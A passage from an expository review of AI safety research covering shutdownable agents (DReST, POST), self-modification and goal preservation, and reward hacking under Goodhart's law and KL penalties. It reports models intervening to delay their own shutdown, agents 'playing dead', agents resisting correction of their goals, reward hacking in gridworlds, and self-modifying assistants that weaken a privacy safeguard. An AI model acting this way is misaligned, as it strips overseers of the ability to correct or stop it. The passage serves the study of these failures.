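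The higher Usefulness of DReST agents in new gridworlds surprised the experimenters, who suspect that random choice prevents overfitting. That is plausible, but the result could also come from more tuning, since for PPO they tried 48 combinations of settings with DReST and only 18 with the default reward. Usefulness is also measured relative to the trajectory length the agent chose, and short trajectories may be easier to complete well.

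### Testing the conclusion as well as the premise

Neutrality and Usefulness measure how closely an agent satisfies POST, which is only the premise of Thornley's argument. They don't measure resistance to shutdown. A perfectly neutral agent in the example gridworld delays its shutdown half the time. The gridworld results therefore show that training can make agents approximately satisfy POST, though only roughly in unfamiliar gridworlds. Testing the rest of the argument requires training an agent on choices between trajectories and then offering it lotteries in which it must give up something it values to delay shutdown.

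In a first attempt, Cullen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on text descriptions of gridworlds until it scored 1.00 for Usefulness and 0.97 for Neutrality. They then gave it 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. The DReST model did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model with default training. But a model that answered at random would do so about 50% of the time, so the 47% could reflect noise rather than neutrality.

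A June 2026 write-up of the project, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes a better test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts describes a task, such as writing a policy memo, and the model chooses between a good and a bad result at each of two running times. After training, both models scored above 0.99 for Neutrality on new tasks.

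The test prompts replace these guaranteed outcomes with probabilities. In one, a model is drafting a mayor's speech and has a 60% chance of early shutdown. The draft will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, for an average of 6.0. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the work this takes lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The average still rises to 6.5, so a model that maximizes its expected score should intervene, while one that satisfies non-payment should not.

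| Model | Average probability of intervening | Prompts where intervening is the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

This is the best evidence for the proposal, because the models never practiced on such lotteries and their probability of intervening still moved in the predicted direction, to well below 50%. The theorem implies a probability of zero, however, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in these models. They may not satisfy POST on such prompts, or they may accept a loss to get one outcome rather than another when they have no preference between the two. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations, and Thornley and colleagues list direct tests of the assumptions as future work.

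Qwen and Llama behaved differently on the control prompts. Qwen favored intervening when this improved the score at each length, was nearly indifferent when it left the scores unchanged, and weakly avoided it when it was harmful. This matches the theory, including its gap, because a nearly indifferent model delays shutdown about half the time when doing so doesn't affect its scores. Llama was reluctant to intervene even when this improved the score at each length. It seems to have learned something closer to "leave the shutdown time alone", which may be safer but is not what the theorem describes.

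### Is neutrality worth its cost?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares a neutral agent to a taxpayer who reasons, "Either I will go to jail or I won't, and in both cases I'd be better off not having paid, so I shouldn't pay." The taxpayer ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of time it might run before shutdown, but ignores that it could bring about the better length.

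Thornley had already answered this kind of objection in a footnote. The taxpayer's reasoning fails because the taxpayer would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. A POST-agent has no preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so it is not irrational by its own standards. But its users may well prefer the longer trajectory, and they are worse off if they get the shorter one.

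Thorstad argues that this loss can be arbitrarily large. If the coin worth 4 in the example gridworld were worth 100, an agent that always pressed the button would collect 100 per run and a neutral agent would average 51, yet both would have a Usefulness of 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The "shutdownability tax" that Thornley and colleagues call small is the extra training that DReST requires, not this loss.

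Thornley replies that a deployed agent would face lotteries and so wouldn't pick its running time at random. It would act like an agent that maximizes expected utility but is certain it cannot affect its chance of shutdown. Such an agent can still work hard, but it loses the benefit of making a sacrifice to get more time. That loss is half a point out of 6.5 in the speech example, but it could be much larger in a long project. Cullen and colleagues leave measuring the loss to future work.

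Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary. An earlier theorem by Thornley implies that, under certain conditions, agents will try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. Thorstad objects that nobody in that model has asked the agent to stop. An agent that prefers to continue might still stop when asked, just as a dog may drop something foul on command even though it would prefer to eat it. As in the off-switch game, the request is also evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that respects human wishes would comply.

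That is a fair criticism of the theorem as a prediction about well-meaning agents, but Thornley intends POST as a third line of defense, in case an agent doesn't share human goals and isn't reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Its value then depends on whether POST is easier to train than those other properties. Thornley expects it to be, because the condition is simple and trainers can observe a trajectory's length directly, but no experiment has yet compared the three.

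Even a perfect POST-agent could cause trouble by creating other agents. In a comment on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of its authors concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that it won't, but adds that exact copies would also be neutral. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing, the author argues, so people would probably notice.

### Small changes that preserve shutdown

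An agent that shuts down in testing might not do so in a slightly different environment. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* addresses this problem by proof, without simulations or measurements. It represents shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent cannot leave.

The first result covers policies within ε of optimal. If all of them reach a safe state in fewer than N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead". Similarity is measured with a bisimulation metric, which compares states by their rewards and by where their actions lead, so splitting one state into two that behave almost identically counts as a small change.

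An agent plays dead when it goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and an agent that settles there may never shut down. The theorem assumes that agents don't play dead, so anyone applying it would have to rule this out separately.

The second result covers fixed policies, such as a trained language model. The states include numerical representations of the model's input text, and the actions are the tokens it can produce. If small changes in the input cause only limited changes in the output, the result bounds how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as inputs move away from those used in testing. It does not require the model to be optimal or to have a known reward function.

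A simulation could estimate the average effect by changing transition probabilities at random and recording how long agents take to shut down. But random changes would rarely produce a convincing imitation of the shutdown state, so the simulation would probably miss playing dead altogether.

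## Goal preservation when a self-modifying agent makes small errors

A change in the environment, or one that an agent makes to itself, can stop the agent from shutting down. An agent that can edit its own code could even give itself a new goal. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an intelligent agent would avoid this, because future versions that share its present goal are more likely to achieve it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a theorem about perfectly rational agents. Tětek and colleagues then proved that tiny errors in decision-making can undermine this result.

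### Three ways to judge a self-modification

At each step, the agent in the model acts on the world and chooses the policy that will make its next decision. It can keep its current policy or switch to any other that a computer program can express. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, which then determines its policy. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent discounts later steps by γ.

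Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Type of agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | Response to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future (both versions give the same result) | Uses it |
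| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have after the change | Leaves it alone |

The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its goal because it expects to keep playing chess as before, so it might make a harmful one by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win after such a change, which is bad by its present standards.

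The theorem covers realistic agents whose initial policy is optimal. At every later step, the agent's current policy chooses an action exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the one the initial policy would have chosen, so the agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself. Hibbard (2011) had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that agents will not choose to change their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues note that his proof showed only that a harmless optimal policy exists, while theirs shows that all optimal policies are harmless.

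The guarantee doesn't cover the agent's inputs, so the chess agent might still alter the chess program to report false wins. Preserving a goal is also undesirable if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function, and that it may remove its own ability to learn values or explore if these abilities lower its expected utility.

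### Four small imperfections

Tětek and colleagues kept the model but dropped the assumption of perfect rationality. They measured an agent's loss at step t as the difference between the most discounted utility it could get from then on and the amount it can expect. They did not discount this loss back to the start. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible loss is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The last column of the table uses this γ and ε = 0.01.

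| Imperfection | Definition | Largest loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | The agent's first choice, including its choice of next policy, is within ε of the best expected total | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01, rising to 10 |
| Wrong utility | The agent misjudges the utility of any step by at most ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | The agent's probability for any set of next observations is off by at most ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
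| Wrong discounting | The agent's γ is lower than the correct one | A longer formula in both discount factors | 87 out of 100, if the correct γ is 0.99 |

Only the bound for suboptimal choice depends on t.

| Step | Suboptimal choice | Wrong utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 |

The growth comes from discounting, because a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. The agent stays within its limit as long as this discounted loss is at most ε. Losing everything from step 67 onward counts as 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, so an agent within 0.01 of optimal could adopt a series of policies that act perfectly for 66 steps and are worthless afterward. Tětek and colleagues use this construction to show that their bound is nearly exact.

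An agent with the wrong utility, beliefs or discount factor still optimizes perfectly by its own standards. Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to it, so it never adopts a policy that is worse by those standards. The error in its standards and the possible loss both stay the same at every step.

That constant loss can still be very large. An agent might choose between a utility of 1 per step for seven steps with nothing afterward, and nothing for seven steps with 1 per step forever after. With a discount factor of 0.9, these options are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so the agent chooses the first. If the correct factor is 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent gives up 86 of a possible 100.

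The theorem for suboptimal choice assumes that an agent unable to modify itself stays within ε of optimal in every situation, whereas a self-modifying agent has to meet that limit only at the start. The stricter assumption excludes fixed policies such as "act perfectly for 66 steps, then stop", which would lose just as much as the self-modifying agent. The theorem therefore does not show that rewriting itself makes an agent decline. The danger is that a rewrite can remove whatever was keeping the agent's errors small.

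Whether the loss matters also depends on why the agent discounts. If its users care as little about step 67 as the agent does, they have lost only 0.01. Tětek and colleagues reply that designers may discount for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of planning far ahead, while still caring about the distant future. A more patient agent declines more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the ceiling rises to 100, and the bound doesn't reach it until step 918.

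### From the worst case to typical errors

This worst-case proof shows that no better guarantee is possible under these assumptions, but it doesn't show that agents will decline at this rate. The example depends on an agent that saves its whole error allowance for a moment when discounting has made the loss from failure small.

Tětek and colleagues analyzed random errors in utility and beliefs. In one environment they constructed, an agent whose utility estimates were randomly 0.01 too high or too low would lose 0.05 on average, a quarter of the worst-case loss. They give no similar result for suboptimal choice, which is the only imperfection that compounds.

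A simple calculation suggests how different the typical case could be. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, but each step carries the same small chance of a rewrite that permanently reduces its utility to 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent is within 0.01 of optimal if that chance is at most about 1 in 9,000. By step 67, there is a 0.7% chance that it has made such a rewrite, and the average loss is about 0.08 instead of 10. But after about 6,200 steps, half of such agents have made one.

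Correction changes the long-run result. If operators have a 1% chance per step of repairing a ruined agent, the share of ruined agents levels off at about 1%. This assumes that a ruined agent accepts repair, but an agent that has acquired a wrong goal might resist it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can rewrite itself without limit. Allowing fewer rewrites would reduce the risk from random errors but wouldn't improve the worst case, since a single bad rewrite is enough to cause it. Restricting what a rewrite can change would help more, though Tětek and colleagues suspect that an agent in a complex environment could eventually turn limited access to itself into almost unlimited access.

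A simulation could replace these invented rates with errors from an actual planning or learning algorithm. It could then vary the agent's access to its own code and the operators' ability to repair it. Nobody seems to have simulated the theorem this way, but several experiments relax some of its assumptions.

### Agents that don't know what a change will do

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent knows how each action will modify it, and they named relaxing this assumption as an important next step. The whisky-and-gold gridworld of Leike and colleagues relaxes it, since the agent has to discover that whisky makes most of its moves random. Q-learning resembles the ignorant agent because it ignored this effect and drank the whisky, while Sarsa took the effect into account and is closer to the realistic agent.

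Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later tested four language models on the same gridworld task without training them on it. They reported average scores of 43.8 to 47.9, against an estimated maximum of about 45. They call the task nearly solved, which may be too generous because walking around the whisky earns only 44 in another recent version of the gridworld. If the layouts match, an average of 47.9 means the model often drank the whisky and still reached the gold, which should be difficult if its moves were mostly random.

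The other version is in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), where the agents also rewrite themselves to a limited extent. After every three attempts, a language model revises the written rules that it will follow next. With fixed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both walked through the whisky and scored −4. One round of revision raised the score to 44, even when the models were given only their rewards.

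Claude Sonnet was supposed to travel clockwise around a track in a boat race, and with fixed instructions it scored 20 on the designer's hidden measure. When it revised its rules using only rewards, its median score fell to −10. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5. The model had adopted rules that were worse by the measure it was revising them to improve, so this was suboptimal self-modification. The experiment had only three runs of three rounds each, and at least one run kept the full score. When the model also received a warning after each dangerous move, it scored 20 in every run.

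### Do errors persist from one version to the next?

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether errors accumulate. Language models repeatedly edited programs that decide whether an agent has permission to act. In each generation, a model proposed two new versions, and a controller ran tests to decide which version to use. If neither passed, the current program was kept.

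The experimenters took 42 programs that had already become unsafe and continued from each in two ways. After six generations, 14 were still unsafe when the model edited the current version each time, compared with one when it edited the original, correct program. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs either way. In a separate experiment on user consent, all 72 lineages began with correct programs. After 12 generations, 33.3% were safe when each edit started from the current version and 90.3% when it started from the original.

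A rewrite can also be harmless at first and become dangerous later. Some programs saved time by storing a permission instead of checking it for every request. They passed every initial test but became unsafe when the experimenters introduced permissions that someone else could revoke. In one set of 48 histories, a controller that relied on old test scores kept 22 unsafe programs in use, even though a correct alternative was available each time. Retesting the stored programs under the new conditions removed all 22, but some of the replacements failed on new combinations of events.

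These results support the idea that correction can prevent lasting decline. In the 12-generation experiment, the programs that had to pass full tests throughout were all correct at the end, and their running costs fell by more than 43%, not counting testing. But Zhang and colleagues assumed the tests were correct, and the language model that did the editing never changed. A bad edit could therefore persist, but unlike in the theorem, it could not make the editor worse at judging the next one.

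*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that revised their own instructions, memory or tools while working on ordinary tasks with identical assistants that could not. The self-modifying assistants had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for the others. One assistant had rewritten a tool so that it no longer removed sensitive details by default. The true gap may be smaller, because the experimenters searched for tasks on which the self-modifying assistant failed and the other did not. The larger gap that the paper reports, 43.9% against 0%, covers only the cases that this search selected. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had earlier found that safety can degrade as an agent accumulates memories, even with a leading model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

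Self-modification could also make an agent harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that edits that improve an agent's performance can reduce its ability to learn from later feedback. The agent might then become impossible to correct even if it never had a reason to resist correction.

In at least one clear case, the change went in the other direction. In Gatys and Cheng (2026), *SIGMA*, a language model wrote its own training tasks from a description of how it should behave, then graded its own answers and learned from the grades. Its score on a test of misaligned behavior in agents fell from 79.1 to 3.8, and its harmfulness score on another test fell from 22.6 to 14.8. A model that makes mistakes can thus improve its own alignment, at least when it has a written standard to train toward, whereas the agent in the theorem has only its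 own judgment.

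## Optimizing a flawed reward: random environments and heavy-tailed errors

An agent that keeps its original goal can still do harm if that goal was wrong. Designers can seldom write down everything they care about, so they train agents on a proxy reward that approximates the true objective. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Pressure to do well in exams, for instance, makes students learn more, until some of them find that cheating raises their marks faster.

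Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe to optimize. This is a worst-case result, because it shows only that some pair of policies exists for which switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. An ordinary learner might never make that switch. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often imperfect optimizers run into the problem in randomly generated environments. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a standard safeguard in language model training prevents it.

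### Rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its discounted visits, as in the power-seeking theorems, but count visits to each state-action pair. With two states and two actions, every policy becomes a list of four numbers. The lists for all policies fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are deterministic policies.

A policy's value is again visits times reward, so each reward function is linear on the polytope and points in one direction. Optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the polytope. The angle between two reward functions, measured within the space the polytope occupies, shows how much they disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically.

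Suppose the polytope is a triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1.2,1). The true reward at a point (x, y) is x − 0.5y and the proxy is x + 0.5y, so the angle between them is about 53°. Training starts at (0,0) and follows steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the start | 0 | 0 |
| (1.11, 0.56), where the path meets the right-hand edge | 1.39 | 0.83 |
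| (1.2,1), the best corner for the proxy | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| (1,0), the best corner for the true reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The path first runs straight in the proxy's direction. True reward must rise there because the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. At the right-hand edge, the path can't go further in that direction, so it follows the edge up to the corner at (1.2,1). The proxy keeps rising along the edge, but true reward falls from 0.83 to 0.70. The path never reaches (1,0), where true reward is highest.

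Hitting an edge can lower the true reward only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the edge. That second angle is 38° here, so a proxy within 38° of the true reward is safe at this edge. In a larger environment the path hits one boundary after another, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle to the perpendicular shrinks along the way. A drop therefore becomes more likely with each new boundary.

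### How often true reward falls

Real learning algorithms only roughly follow steepest ascent, so the experiment used two bounded agents. One maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The other is Boltzmann-rational and chooses actions according to their optimal long-run value. Reducing the first agent's bonus or the second agent's temperature moves that agent from nearly random to nearly optimal behavior. Karwowski and colleagues tried 27 levels of this optimization pressure and recorded a drop whenever the true reward at the highest level was below its earlier peak.

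| Environment | How it works | Range of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Two opposite corners of a square grid end the episode | 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 |
| Cliff | The bottom row of the grid is a cliff, and an agent moving beside it may slip and fall in | 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 |
| Random MDP | Two of the states end the episode | 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions |
| Tree | The agent descends a branching tree, where half the leaves end the episode and half lead back to the root | 2 to 9 levels |

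In most environments, the program drew rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 for states that end the episode and between −1 and 0 for all others. Cliff cells could have rewards as low as −5. Some gridworlds instead had a randomly chosen path between the two corners that carried no penalty. For each environment, the program drew two reward functions in the same way and set between 10% and 90% of their values to zero. It used one function as the true reward and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other.

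True reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, and the choice of agent made little difference. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't require a perfect optimizer or a proxy designed to mislead. But in about four cases out of five, optimizing the proxy at the highest level tested did not lower true reward.

The 19.3% figure describes this particular collection of environments and proxies, and it includes drops of any size. Random MDPs make up about 35% of the data because they had the most combinations of settings. Ten proxies share each environment, so the 30,400 points come from at most 3,040 independent draws.

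The choice of proxies matters even more, as the triangle shows. Suppose an experimenter makes proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated reward at right angles to it, in the direction (0.5,1). If the unrelated reward makes up less than 21% of the mixture, training ends at the best corner, (1,0). If it makes up more than 70%, the path follows the upper edge and true reward rises all the way to 0.70. True reward drops only for mixtures between these two thresholds. Mixtures spread evenly from 0% to 100% would give a drop in 48% of cases, mixtures up to 20% would never give one, and mixtures between 25% and 65% always would.

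Karwowski and colleagues then varied one setting at a time in random MDPs and measured the drop as a share of the gap between the worst and best policies. The angle between the rewards had the clearest effect, with a correlation of 0.29, and more distant proxies also peaked earlier. Drops were larger for far-sighted agents than for short-sighted ones, and smaller when rewards were sparser. The number of states had no detectable effect.

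The effect of the number of actions, which the paper describes as surprisingly significant, is statistically significant but small. The correlation is −0.06, and the fitted line implies that going from 2 actions to 16 shrinks the average drop by less than 0.2 percentage points. Average drops were small throughout, at about 3% of the gap or less when runs without a drop are included. Over-optimization thus causes only a small loss in a typical random MDP, and large drops are exceptions.

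### Stopping before the drop

If training can stop at the peak, the drop does no harm. The difficulty is that nobody can see the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues assume instead that the designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. They prove that moving from one policy to another can lower some true reward within that limit if and only if

(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

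The distance is between the two policies' lists of visits. Under steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance never rises. A designer can therefore stop as soon as it falls below the threshold, and this gives the best guarantee available along that path for the worst true reward within the limit.

In the triangle, sin 53° is 0.8 and the proxy's length is 1.12, so the threshold is 0.89. The proxy gains 1.12 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only 0.69 along the edge, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops training exactly at the edge, where true reward peaks at 0.83.

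The result depends on knowing θ. A designer who believed the angle was at most 30° would use a threshold of 0.56, continue to the corner and lose as much as someone with no rule. Stopping early can also mean missing out on reward. The reward (0.2,1.1) is as far from the proxy as the true reward is, but on the other side. If it were the true reward, stopping at the edge would yield 0.83, while continuing would yield 1.34. The designer can't tell the two cases apart, so following the rule means giving up a possible gain to avoid a possible loss.

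In the tests, the early-stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward. The program could calculate the exact angle between the two rewards because it had generated both, whereas a designer would have to estimate it, for example by having experts judge a sample of behavior. Even with the exact angle, stopping early sacrificed a lot of true reward.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median |
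|---|---|---|
| Random MDP | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Gridworld | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Gridworld with a free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

(Ranges cover the two agents.)

The average over all runs is about 26%. Even in the runs where unrestricted training caused a drop, the rule usually did not improve the result. A line fitted to those runs implies that stopping early matched unrestricted training only when the drop it prevented was about 21% of the gap between the worst and best policies. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. They also sketch an alternative that gives up less reward. It pauses training at the stopping point, collects better information about the true reward and then continues. They prove that this method eventually reaches the optimal policy, but they did not test it.

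A later approach replaces the angle with a correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarizes 2025 work by Laidlaw and colleagues, which assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under a trusted reference policy. Their method penalizes an agent for visiting states and actions at different rates from that policy, with a weight proportional to √(1 − r²), and has a proven lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) corresponds to sin θ in the stopping rule. As with the angle, the designer cannot determine r without knowledge of the true reward.

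Knowing the right weight may not be enough either. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three agents in several gridworlds: a safe one, one that exploited a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. It checks whether any weight on such a penalty would rank the third agent above the other two. In many cases, over ten random seeds per environment, no weight did. This happens, for example, when the exploit earns more proxy reward than the real improvement and departs no further from safe behavior. The finding doesn't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a minimum improvement, not the best policy.

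Limiting the agent's capability is another way to stop early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a capable enough agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximizes a proxy that carries too little information about the true reward. It also proves that, under a mild condition, some proxy combined with some limit on capability does better than today's level of performance, but the theorem doesn't give the value of that limit.

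### KL penalties and extreme errors

The developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. To keep it from exploiting errors in those scores, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

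average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the new policy makes a response more common, that response adds to the divergence its new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability rose. A policy can therefore make a very rare response millions of times more likely with only a small penalty, as long as the response remains rare.

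Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward U as the sum of true utility V and an error X. The outcome of optimizing U depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

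In the table, a policy produces responses that score above a threshold t with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves like the starting model. This raises its average reward by at least about 1, whatever the threshold. The heavy-tailed case assumes that the starting model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal tail |
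|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 5,000 |

With a heavy-tailed reward, the KL divergence needed to reach a given average reward approaches zero as the high-reward responses become rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, so a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. The proof applies to language models because each step only adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the starting model in the limit, because it has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

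With a normal tail, aiming for extreme scores is a poor strategy, because shifting the whole distribution of scores up by 1 requires a KL divergence of only 0.5, compared with 5 or more in the table. If V and X are independent and both standard normal, the best policy improves them equally. Average utility then rises by the square root of the KL divergence, so weakening the penalty always increases average utility. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for independent, light-tailed V and X, provided that V has no upper limit.

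That guarantee requires more than a light-tailed error. An exponential distribution is light-tailed, but if the error is exponential with mean 1, a policy can raise that mean to m with a KL divergence of only m − 1 − ln m. If β is below 1, the regularized reward then grows without limit as m increases, while utility stays the same. The theorem excludes this case only implicitly, through its assumption that an optimal policy exists for every β.

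The heavy-tailed result also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL divergence would grow during training, which might still improve utility. They are more worried about developers who cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hit a target. A model under such a cap can earn more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, offsetting the added divergence by letting its other responses get worse. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the catastrophe but can create a new flaw. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

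### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues then checked the assumption in two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Their checks included plots against normal and exponential distributions and the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how heavy a tail is.

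Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the plots did not show whether they were heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the results for Llama's texts, since no developer would start from a model that writes random tokens.

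In the last row of the table, the starting model exceeds the threshold once in a trillion responses, which is too rare to measure with 16,000 samples. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used an optimization method to search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, but Llama would produce it with a probability of roughly 10^(−582). A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could always give one of the best 1 in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary responses, so the sequence is useless as an exploit.

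These measurements are of the total score, not the error. A light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely, though not impossible. The measurements also date from 2024 and cover only two small models. Newer evidence is limited but agrees with them. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows two sets of 5,000 scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, with upper tails close to a normal curve.

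Tail estimates are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked whether their estimates were stable. In Zhou's own tests on toxicity scores, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index, a standard measure of heaviness, by 0.28 when estimated from 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. Scores for four language models also appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2. When Zhou converted the scores from probabilities to log-odds, the indices fell to about zero or slightly below, which indicates light tails.

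In both cases the mistake made a tail look heavier or more variable than it was, so Zhou's results give no particular reason to think that Starling's tails are actually heavy. But they show that whether a tail is heavy depends on the scale of the scores. Two reward models can rank every response identically even if one has a light tail and the other a heavy one.

### Training with heavy tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* to construct an example of the case that Kwa and colleagues had not found. They raised a small reward model's scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10, kept the signs, and trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the results. At a power of 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004, but the ranking stays the same. A stronger reward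 model, not used in training, served as a proxy for true utility.

With a KL penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose at first and then collapsed while the training reward mostly kept climbing. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

1/(α − 1) × log Σ P(x)^α × Q(x)^(1−α)

This measure increases much more than KL divergence when a policy makes rare responses common. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table above, the divergence of order 2 rises from 2.4 to 4.6 to 9.2, while the KL divergence falls toward zero. In the experiments, penalties based on divergences of order 2 to 10 prevented the collapse, and the stronger model's ratings typically rose and then leveled off.

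Zhang and colleagues also prove that limiting Rényi divergence limits the average reward when tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some θ above 0. The theorem doesn't cover power laws, which shrink more slowly, and the penalty fails for some of them. For example, if the starting model's reward exceeded t with probability 1/t^1.5 instead of 1/t³, the divergence of order 2 would also fall toward zero.

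A second experiment produced heavy tails without altering the scores. A language model learned to send raw token numbers to a reward model with 8 billion parameters, an attack that can earn high scores for nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's ratings rose and then fell. With penalties of order 2 and 4, the ratings approached a plateau. A reward model with light-tailed scores on ordinary text can therefore still produce heavy tails when a language model searches for its flaws.

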